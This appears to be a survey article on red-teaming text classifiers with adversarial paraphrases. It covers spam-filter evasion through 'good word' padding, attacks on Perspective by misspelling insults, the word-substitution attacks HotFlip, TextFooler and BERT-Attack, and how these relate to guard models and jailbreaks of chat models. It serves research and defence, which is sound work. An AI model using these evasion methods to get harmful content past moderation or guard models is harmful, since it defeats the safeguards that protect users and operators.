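# Red-teaming content classifiers with learned adversarial paraphrases: methods and their history

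## What is an adversarial paraphrase of a filtered text?

An adversarial paraphrase is a rewrite that keeps a text's meaning but changes a content classifier's verdict on it. A content classifier is a model that gives a text a label or a score, such as "abusive" or "allowed", that a larger system acts on. Email services use these classifiers to divert spam, websites use them to hold back insulting comments, and companies that run chat models use them, under the name guard models, to screen users' requests and the models' answers. A spammer might write an adversarial paraphrase to get an advert into inboxes. Researchers and the filter's own operators also write them, or train models to write them, to find out how much the verdict depends on wording alone. This is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does.

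### From a score to a verdict

Many content classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* (2025), a lesson in its machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.95, only the first does.

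Some services return both the score and the verdict. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free classifier for developers, shows the output for a still from a war film. The service flags the image for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. OpenAI also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to recalibrate rules they have built on the scores.

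A classifier's false positives are harmless texts that it flags, and its false negatives are harmful texts that it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging a text reduces false positives but increases false negatives. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on public collections of email, with the chat model Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. After the filter was recalibrated to limit false alarms, its false-positive rate fell from 0.040 to 0.008. Its recall (the share of bad emails it catches) also fell, from 0.938 to 0.875, which means it missed 125 of every 1,000 bad emails instead of 62.

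Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common bad emails are and on what a miss costs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, puts the expected cost of a filter as

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where FA and Miss are the rates of the two errors, π is the share of harmful texts in the traffic, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With the email figures above and 2 percent bad emails, the recalibrated filter is the cheaper one unless a miss costs about 25 times as much as a false alarm. With 20 percent bad emails, the break-even point drops to about 2.

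Operators whose traffic is mostly harmless therefore have good reason to tolerate misses. Guard models in production run at a small false-positive rate for this reason, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). This helps an attacker, because a rewrite doesn't have to lower the score much to get below a high threshold. The cost formula also treats the miss rate as fixed, although an attacker tries to raise it.

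### The attack as a constrained search

Write s(x) for the score of a text x and t for the threshold. The verdict f(x) is "flagged" if s(x) is at least t, and "allowed" otherwise. The attacker starts from a text x with true label y, which the classifier gets right, and searches for a rewrite x′ that meets three conditions:

- f(x′) ≠ y, so the verdict on the rewrite differs from the true label;
- sim(x, x′) ≥ τ, where sim is some measure of similarity in meaning and τ is a minimum that the tester has set;
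- x′ reads naturally.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) use nearly this formulation for attacks on automated fact-checkers. They add a yes-or-no check that the claim's core assertion has survived, and they count a rewrite only if it passes every test.

The three conditions omit the requirement that y be the true label of x′ as well as of x. Without it, the classifier's verdict on x′ could be correct. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) uses an oracle, a function that always returns the true label, but applies it only to the original text and relies on the constraints to preserve the label in the rewrite. *R&R* (2021), which describes a method for generating adversarial sentences, explicitly requires that human readers would still give the rewrite the label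 y. Its search is based on the assumption that high similarity will ensure this, and people make the final check.

The assumption can fail in both directions. *HotFlip* (2017), an early work on attacks that change single characters or words, notes that replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a sentiment classifier's output, so that change is not an evasion. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the reverse case, using a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true label.

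An invented example may help. A film site hides any review that its classifier scores at 0.50 or more for negativity, and a tester requires a similarity of at least 0.80. The original review runs "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat, and I left before the end." It scores 0.94, and the site hides it. Here are four rewrites, with made-up numbers:

| Rewrite | Similarity | Score | Verdict | Outcome |
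|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The story is slow, the humour doesn't work, and I walked out early." | 0.93 | 0.88 | Hidden | Sound paraphrase, same verdict: the attempt fails |
| "The plot races, the jokes land, and I stayed until the end." | 0.84 | 0.07 | Shown | The meaning has changed, so the new verdict is right |
| "Plot drag, joke flat, me left end before." | 0.85 | 0.41 | Shown | Nobody writes like this: invalid |
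| "The story takes its time, hardly a joke earns its laugh, and I was on the bus home well before the credits." | 0.82 | 0.36 | Shown | Adversarial paraphrase |

The second rewrite passes the similarity test even though it praises the film, because it shares most of its words and structure with the original. Measuring similarity without such errors is a hard problem in itself. Which rewrites get through also depends on the site's threshold. At 0.90 the site would have let the first rewrite through, while at 0.30 it would have caught the last one, probably along with a number of lukewarm but favourable reviews.

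Even a very small change can fool a real classifier. Morris and colleagues give the example of a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" changed the verdict of a classifier built on the language model BERT from negative to positive.

The choice of constraints for the search depends on who is attacking and why. Morris and colleagues sort them into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original's characters, and non-suspicion, which means that a reader shouldn't notice any tampering. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing an illegal PDF may not care about looking suspicious, since the readers already know what is going on. The overlap constraint mostly doesn't apply to paraphrases, because a good paraphrase may share few words with its source. Changes to text can't be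 required to be invisible, as they often are in research on images, because two different strings of text are always visibly different.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked texts for which a valid rewrite changes the verdict. This rate depends on how validity is tested, so two success rates are comparable only if their validity tests are comparable. For example, a tester who checked only the similarity score would have counted the film review as a success at the second rewrite.

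### What the attacker sees, and how often

The search for an adversarial paraphrase can be easy or have almost nothing to guide it, depending on what the target classifier (the one under test) returns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond its responses, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between.

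An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes in the input would affect the score, and use them to find the words that keep it high. An attacker with score feedback has to find those words by trial. If deleting "drags" from the film review lowers the score from 0.94 to, say, 0.85, the attacker learns that the word mattered. *R&R* assumes this kind of access, with probabilities for every class but no gradients. Under label-only feedback, both versions of the review come back as "hidden", so the attacker learns very little from the trial.

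In practice, a classifier's score can add almost no information to its label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one. Such scores also leave the defender almost no room to tune the threshold. Holding false positives to one percent left that guard with only about a tenth of its recall.

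An attacker who can't query the target at all may still be able to train or borrow a substitute classifier, attack it with full access, and submit the results to the real target in the hope that they fool it too. NIST reports that researchers got past the email protection of the security firm Proofpoint with the help of a shadow model they had trained.

The query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit a text to the target. Published budgets vary enormously. Bethany and colleagues allow ten queries per claim, each returning only a true-or-false verdict, reasoning that commercial services limit and charge for access. NIST says recent black-box techniques, across all kinds of data, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) mention a gradient-guided attack on chat models that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each,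 or 256,000 queries in total.

Nasr and colleagues don't think a tester should limit the computing used in an attack. They want to learn whether a defence works, and they don't consider it secure if a day's computing on rented hardware can defeat it. Bethany and colleagues instead ask roughly what an outsider could do to a deployed service without running into its limits. Both questions seem worth asking. But a low success rate at ten queries is weak evidence that no adversarial paraphrase exists, and a high rate at 256,000 queries doesn't show much about what an ordinary user with an account could do.

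### Single attempts, repeated attempts and learned attackers

An attacker allowed more than one query can use repeated sampling, which means making several independent attempts and keeping any that works. If each attempt on a text succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 10 this is about 0.40, so an attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can look much more effective over ten, even though it has learned nothing. The formula applies to each text separately. If the attack succeeds on the first attempt for 5 percent of texts and never succeeds for the rest, its success rate after ten attempts is still 5 percent.

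Iterative feedback means revising each attempt based on earlier results. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, from the older documentation of a commenting system for websites, describes an everyday version. If a comment scores above 0.8 (the default), the software warns the commenter, who may revise it before posting. A revision that still scores too high goes to a human moderator. Moderators see a probability but the commenter sees only a warning, so the commenter gets label-only feedback and two attempts. Many commenters presumably tone the comment down, which changes what it says, so the new verdict is correct. A commenter who keeps the insult and changes only the phrasing has carried out an evasion attack by hand. Only experiments can show how much iteration gains over the same number of independent attempts.

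The attacker may be a person or a program, and a program may be prompted or learned. Bethany and colleagues use a prompted attacker, in which one language model rewrites the text and a second revises the first model's instructions after each failure, without changing either model's weights. A learned attacker is a rewriting model whose weights are trained on a classifier's responses. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) trains one by rewarding rewrites that the classifier mislabels and that still meet the constraints. Nasr and colleagues use both kinds against chat models: a genetic search in which a language model suggests the mutations, and a reinforcement-learning attack that also updates the attacking model's weights.

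The difference affects how one should count queries. A learned attacker applies what it learned from earlier texts to new ones, so after a training run that used a great many queries, it may need only one for each new text. Counting only the queries made during the attack makes the attacker look more efficient than it is.

### Evasion and jailbreaking

Evasion changes the label a classifier gives to an input. A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model give an answer it was trained to refuse. NIST classifies evasion as an attack on predictive systems and jailbreaking as "misuse enablement", a category it reserves for generative systems.

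The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why evasion attacks on classifiers and jailbreaks of chat models are hard to measure on one scale. A classifier's correct output depends on its input. Swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers must require that the altered input stay close to the original. They rarely impose such a limit on jailbreaks, because a chat model is never supposed to produce harmful content, whatever the input. Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks. An evasion attack succeeds if the label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is really harmful, and testers commonly leave that judgement to another language model, which also makes mistakes.

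Nasr and colleagues instead stress continuity, describing attacks on chat models as instances of problems the field has studied for a decade. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible because one concerns how to test a defence and the other concerns what counts as a success.

In a deployed chat service, either kind of attack can succeed without the other. If a rewritten request gets past the guard model but the chat model declines it, the attack has achieved evasion but not a jailbreak. A jailbreak requires no evasion when no guard model screens the traffic. A success rate for the whole service therefore doesn't show whether the guard model or the chat model failed.

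### Why defenders attack their own filters

A filter's ordinary test accuracy is measured on texts whose writers mostly weren't trying to get past it. Even a formal guarantee may cover only one kind of error. Bista and colleagues' guarantee limits false alarms on legitimate messages, provided that future messages resemble those used for calibration, but it doesn't limit how many bad messages get through after someone rewords them. Estimating that number requires rewording bad messages and running them through the filter.

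The attacks used for testing also have to be strong. NIST describes past defences that looked sound against weak attackers but broke under stronger ones, and it recommends testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. It gives the same reason for studying white-box attacks, which test a system against the worst case, however unrealistic their assumptions.

Defenders can learn from successful attacks. In adversarial training, they add the texts that fooled the classifier to its training data, with the correct labels. Bethany and colleagues instead found four recurring patterns in the successful rewrites and built a defence around them, which cut the evasion rate by up to 65 percent.

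The worst case may not be the usual one. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation.

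## Where did attacks on text filters begin?

Attacks on text filters began with spam. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the programmer Paul Graham traces Bayesian spam filters to two papers from one 1998 conference. These filters classify a message by how often its words have occurred in earlier spam and in earlier legitimate mail. The better of the two 1998 filters caught only 92 percent of spam and flagged 1.16 percent of legitimate mail. Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* that by August 2003 his own filter was catching more than 99.7 percent of spam. Spammers had by then begun to design messages to get past such filters, and Graham saw only two ways to do it, which were to add more words common in legitimate mail or to use fewer words common in spam.

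### How a filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter compares two probabilities, that a message is spam and that it is legitimate. The "naive" part is an assumption that, within each class, every word occurs independently of the others. The logarithm of the odds then becomes a simple sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

The filter gives each word a fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Other linear filters, such as maximum entropy models (also called logistic regression), add up weights in the same way but learn them differently.

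Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the threshold is 2.0. A watch seller sends "Cheap watches! Click for this offer." The weights below are invented, and "for" and "this" have zero weight.

| Words | Weight | Running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap", "watches", "click", "offer" | 1.6 + 1.2 + 1.3 + 0.9 | 5.0 | Blocked |
| add "attached" | −1.1 | 3.9 | Blocked |
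| add "Thursday" | −0.9 | 3.0 | Blocked |
| add "minutes" | −0.8 | 2.2 | Blocked |
| add "regards" | −0.7 | 1.5 | Delivered |

The message still contains the advert word for word, but it gets through because its total of 1.5 corresponds to an 82 percent probability of spam, and the threshold of 2.0 corresponds to 88 percent. The seller could also have used fewer bad words. If "affordable" weighs 0.2, "timepieces" 0.3 and "visit us" 0.1, then "Affordable timepieces! Visit us for this offer" also totals 1.5.

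A word's position doesn't affect the sum, so the seller can put the four innocent words at the bottom, where few customers will look.

### Learning the good words from the filter

Spammers can't see a filter's weights, and Graham argued in December 2002 that this would protect the filters. He reasoned that the words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and family and the terms of their work, which a spammer has no way of knowing.

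John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, presented two attacks on Bayesian spam filters at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarises both. In the first, he added random words to a short spam without any feedback, and only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also included a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. If the image was fetched, he knew the spam had arrived, and he trained another Bayesian filter on the words added to it. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter.

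He judged this attack effective but impractical, without explaining why. The likely reasons are that it took ten thousand messages to produce a word list for one person, and that the attacker would have received no feedback if that person's mail program didn't load remote images.

An easier way to find good words was to take them from the recipient's web pages and public posts. When a member of a Python mailing list suggested this, Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in *spam classification breaker* that he had tried it. It worked less well than the feedback attack, but around 40 percent of the uncommon words he found near his own email address were "pure ham" (filter writers call legitimate mail "ham"). Graham's argument therefore holds against a spammer who guesses blindly, but much less well against one who looks up the recipient.

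The evidence on attacks without feedback was mixed, and vendors' claims tended to favor their own products. Graham-Cumming notes that two firms selling non-Bayesian systems claimed that added words defeated Bayesian filters, while a firm with a Bayesian system claimed they had little effect. In tests that Greg Wittel and Felix Wu published in 2004, adding 50 common English words got spam past the SpamBayes filter but was ineffective against CRM-114. Critics objected that the test emails had minimal headers, although real filters rely heavily on headers.

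### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalized spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. The classifier first learns from unaltered mail. The adversary then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a spam message below the classifier's spam threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivering the message is worth. If the adversary can only add words, and each word costs the same, the best strategy is to start with the words the classifier most strongly associates with legitimate mail and keep adding until the message passes.

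The classifier responds by identifying the spam messages that an optimal adversary would have turned into a given innocent-looking message. It then includes their probabilities when calculating how likely that message is to be spam.

The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. A delivered spam was worth 20 units. Adding a word or replacing one with a synonym cost one unit, so the adversary could afford about 20 changes. In a third version the price of an added word depended on its length. With a false alarm costing ten times as much as a miss, the filters missed these numbers of the 481 spams:

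| Adversary's method | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not applicable |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words defeated the ordinary filter completely. The adversary-aware filter recovered nearly all the loss without more false alarms, but each side knew the other's costs, and the adversary played exactly the strategy that the filter was designed to counter. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such knowledge is unlikely in practice. A mailing list about linguistics probably also makes innocent words unusually easy to identify.

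The synonym row is the most relevant to paraphrase. Replacing words hurt the ordinary filter a little less than adding words did, but it was much harder to defend against. The aware filter still missed about a third of the spam.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and in each one the adversary trained a new model on the filter's latest outputs. When the adversary overused certain words, the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate email, so the adversary dropped them. Once those words had disappeared from spam, the filter counted them that way again, and the adversary went back to them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

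### Counting the queries

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. They asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages if the filter returned only a label for each one.

Random trials reveal almost nothing if the filter blocks every message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek avoid this by looking for a borderline message. They start with a legitimate email, then remove its words and add words from a spam, one at a time, until the filter just barely labels it spam. In the watch example, that message would have a total of 2.2. Adding any word with a weight below −0.2 would then get it into the inbox, so the attacker can check whether a word helps with one query. To find the strongest good words, the attacker adds a spammy word to the message and sees which good words still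 get it through.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled, and calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The number of queries needed to find those words is in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best word list found without feedback | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
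| Strongest good words found by querying | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

The lists in the top row came from comparing public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers were already using them.

At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But it was much easier to beat with feedback, because it gave some words very large negative weights.

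Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on how many emails they help get past the filter. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. Their filters were also global, with one set of weights for all users, so a word list that beats a provider's filter works on all its customers, whereas Graham-Cumming had to learn the words for one recipient at a time.

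A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), studies the harder problem of getting one particular spam message through with as few changes as possible. The attacker starts from a message that passes and moves it back towards the original spam by undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one, whenever the result still passes. For a linear filter that uses only the presence or absence of each word, Lowd and Meek prove that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also prove that working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is, in general, computationally intractable, but the attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise without knowing this or most other things about the filter.

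In tests, the attack's typical result was within 17 percent of the optimum. It needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes filters and 28 percent against maximum entropy filters, it never found a borderline pair to start from.

Research on attacking text filters has included learning from feedback since it began. By 2005, researchers had trained a model on a filter's responses, designed attacks that used only a filter's verdicts, and counted the queries they used. Their methods learned which words to use but could not compose sentences.

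### From spam to insults

Similar tricks reappeared against newer models used to moderate abuse. In February 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is, meaning how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. They trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people. Visitors to a public demonstration page could type anything and see its score.

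In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine sample phrases from Perspective's web page and edited the insulting words by hand. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put dots or spaces between letters, and kept trying until the toxicity score dropped. The original phrases scored between 79 and 91 percent, and the edited versions scored between 2 and 20 percent. For example, swapping two letters of "stupid" in "It's stupid and wrong" lowered the score from 89 to 17 percent.

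They also added "not" to the phrases so that they no longer insulted anyone, but these versions still scored between 65 and 84 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, a moderation system would have held back six of the nine originals, none of the misspelled insults and four of the harmless denials. This is roughly what we would expect if the score depended mainly on recognising particular words.

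Hosseini and colleagues tested nine hand-picked phrases, which can't establish a success rate, and they found the service somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, which is more worrying for an operator because an attacker could build a dictionary of altered spellings and stop querying the service. The defences they considered all had drawbacks. Nobody can train a model on every variant of every word, and a spelling checker may cause more false alarms. They also suggested temporarily blocking users whose attempts repeatedly fail, which would limit an attacker's query budget.

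In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) studied how to evade hate-speech detectors, including by adding innocuous words such as "love", much as spammers did to get past spam filters. Perspective has changed since 2017, so the 2017 scores apply only to the version in use then. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it after a major update with a new set of adversarial sentences and still found "troubling shortcomings". Researchers won't be able to repeat such tests on the live service after 31 December 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as its last day.

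### Visible edits and untested meaning

A dot in the middle of an insult and a block of unrelated words under an advert are both easy to see, and a defender can write a rule to catch either. Lowd and Meek already expected attackers to disguise the added words. They wrote that a spammer could search the web for paragraphs rich in good words, or use a language model to turn the list of good words into sentences. Either method would make the padding look natural but leave the advert in its original wording.

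Attackers who padded a message or misspelled a word also had little need to check that its meaning was unchanged, because the original statement was still there. The synonym attack of Dalvi and colleagues did need such a check, but its only safeguard was that each replacement had to be listed as a synonym in WordNet, a lexical database. Their filter ignored word order, and nothing in the attack tested whether a synonym suited its sentence. A list of synonyms for "free" may include "gratis", which suits an advert for free delivery, but also "liberated", which does not.

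## How does a word-substitution attack work?

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until the target classifier assigns a different label. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2004 against a filter that gave each word a fixed weight. In later neural classifiers, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the attacker has to work out which words matter in each text. Most of the well-known methods for doing this date from 2017 to 2020.

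### From pixels to words

The first attacks on neural networks mostly targeted image classifiers. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The picture looks the same to a person, but the combined shifts change the label the classifier assigns.

This doesn't carry over directly to text, because an attacker can't move "film" two percent of the way towards "movie". Neural classifiers usually turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) considered shifting those numbers and then picking the nearest real words, but replacing all the words this way produces sentences that look wrong.

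*HotFlip* uses the gradient in a different way. It represents each word as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a single 1. Replacing word a with word b at position i changes two entries, so the attacker can estimate the effect as

rise in loss ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a)

where g(i, w) is the gradient for word w at position i. One forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier give all these gradients at once. A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 600,000 single swaps, and the attacker can rank them all without testing each one. The ranking is only an estimate, because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate all the way from one word to the other. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the best few altered texts at each step and computes new gradients for each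 of them.

Its main experiment attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. The attack could change up to 10 percent of the characters in a text. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of texts, even when success required the classifier to choose the wrong label with at least 90 percent confidence.

Swapping whole words is more likely to change the meaning, so the word-level version has stricter rules. According to *OutFlip* (2021), the attacker chooses the swap with the largest estimated rise in loss, provided that the two words have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. HotFlip also did not replace stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). With one or two swaps per sentence, it fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2 percent of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific"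 changed the classifier's verdict on a scornful remark that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film.

### TextFooler on one sentence

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs only score feedback. It works as follows:

1. Submit the text, then submit it again with each word removed in turn. A word's importance is the drop in the score of the correct label when the word is missing. If removing it changes the verdict, add the rise in the new label's score.
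2. Skip the stop words and start with the most important word. List up to 50 synonyms, which are the words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction.)
3. Discard synonyms with a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence, and discard those that make the sentence too different from the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that produces embeddings for whole sentences.
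4. Submit the remaining versions. If any of them changes the verdict, return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the score most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

TextFooler uses specially adjusted embeddings, because in ordinary ones "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours. In the paper's text, step 3 compares each new version with the original sentence, but in the pseudocode it compares each new version with the latest altered one, which could let small shifts in meaning accumulate.

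Suppose a tester attacks the sentence "A dull script wastes a talented cast" on the earlier imaginary film site, which has a threshold of 0.50. The scores are again invented.

| Step | Versions submitted | Negativity scores | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the full sentence | 0.96 | 1 |
| Remove each word | without "wastes", "dull", "script", "cast", "A", "a", "talented" | 0.58, 0.71, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 8 |
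| Replace "wastes" | "squanders", "misuses" | 0.81, 0.74 | 10 |
| Keep "misuses", replace "dull" | "boring", "dreary", "drab", "blunt" | 0.70, 0.66, 0.46, 0.31 | 14 |

The synonym list for "wastes" also contained "rubbish" and "garbage", which are nouns, and "spends", which changed the sentence too much. Discarding them used no queries, because the filters run on the tester's computer. In the last row, either "drab" or "blunt" would cause the review to be shown. The version with "drab" is closer to the original, so the result after 14 queries is "A drab script misuses a talented cast." If "drab" hadn't been on the list, the tester would have had to use "blunt", which is a synonym for the wrong sense of "dull".

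Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews fell from 86.0 to 11.5 percent, with 16.7 percent of the words changed. When they changed the same share of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from how it chooses which words to change.

The attack also reduced BERT's accuracy at detecting fake news from 97.8 to 19.3 percent. It easily made real news look fake, but making fake news look real was much harder. Someone trying to get misinformation past a filter has to do the latter, so the overall drop in accuracy overstates how useful the attack is for evasion.

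### Genetic search and BERT-Attack

TextFooler never revisits a word it has replaced, so an early choice can lead to a dead end. The earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues avoids this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions of a text and combines the better ones.

The attack starts by making 60 versions of the text. In each version, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms. It finds up to eight near neighbours of that word, keeps the four that a language model rates most plausible in context, and submits those to the classifier to see which scores highest for the wrong label. The first generation can therefore take 240 queries. If no version changes the classifier's label, the attack picks pairs of versions, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance, and combines each pair into a child, taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It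 then changes one more word in each child. The attack stops when a version succeeds or after 20 generations.

The target was a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, which the experiment cut to 100 words. The genetic search succeeded on 97 percent of the reviews, changing an average of 14.7 percent of the words. A greedy search that made the same kind of swap without a population succeeded on 52 percent. On textual entailment, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate was 70 percent, though the altered sentences averaged only nine words, which left little to change. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines a genetic search with word embeddings and claims larger drops in accuracy than earlier attacks.

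*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from BERT, a model trained on enormous amounts of text to predict missing words from their context. TextFooler instead uses a list that gives the same synonyms for a word wherever it appears. BERT-Attack first ranks the words in a sentence much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then runs the whole sentence through BERT once and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates.

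To find substitutes for a word, Li and colleagues give BERT the sentence with the original word left visible. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat" and asked BERT to fill the gap, it might well suggest "dog". Leaving the word visible reduces such changes in meaning, but BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment classifiers the attack also filters out antonyms with a dictionary. Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

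They compared the three attacks on versions of BERT trained for each task. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the classifier's accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The second is the average number of queries per text.

| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy before | Genetic search | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics (43) | 94.2% | 51%; 3,495 | 12.5%; 357 | 10.6%; 213 |
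| Yelp reviews (157) | 95.6% | 31.0%; 6,137 | 6.6%; 743 | 5.1%; 273 |
| IMDB reviews (215) | 90.9% | 45.7%; 6,493 | 13.6%; 1,134 | 11.4%; 454 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8% | 58.3%; 28,508 | 19.3%; 4,403 | 15.5%; 1,558 |

BERT-Attack was only slightly more successful than TextFooler, but it used about 35 to 60 percent as many queries. It also changed fewer words, for example 4.4 percent of an IMDB review compared with TextFooler's 6.1 percent. The figures for genetic search are less reliable because on IMDB and fake news they come from only 50 texts. For TextFooler on Yelp, this comparison gives 743 queries, while TextFooler's own paper gives 827. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the targets were the standard classifiers of 2018 to 2020.

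### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that implements 16 published attacks by splitting each into four parts. The goal defines success, the transformation generates possible changes, the constraints rule some of them out, and the search method selects which to try next. All four attacks discussed so far share the goal of making the classifier output any wrong label.

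| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (words) | words chosen by gradient | word similarity, part of speech, number of changes | beam search |
| Genetic search | neighbours in the adjusted embeddings | word similarity, language-model score, share of words changed | genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | neighbours in the adjusted embeddings | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, most important word first |
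| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | sentence similarity, share of words changed | greedy, most important word first |

The attacks have a lot in common. TextFooler and the genetic search take their synonyms from the same kind of embeddings, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack search in the same order. A new attack often changes only one or two of the parts.

The constraints can make a large difference to an attack's success rate. When Morris and colleagues ran the genetic search on IMDB with stricter language constraints, its success rate was 73.0 percent, compared with the 97.0 percent in the original paper. TextAttack's settings for BERT-Attack accept a sentence similarity as low as 0.2, whereas its settings for BAE, another attack that takes its words from BERT, require about 0.94. (BAE measures similarity over a short window of words around the change, so the two numbers aren't strictly equivalent.)

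Constraints can outweigh the advantage of white-box access. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a small sentiment classifier with an accuracy of 77.3 percent. HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradients, reduced that to 64.6 percent, while TextFooler, which uses only its scores, reduced it to 2.2 percent. HotFlip was less effective because it had tighter limits on which words it could swap and how many.

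### Attacks that see only the verdict

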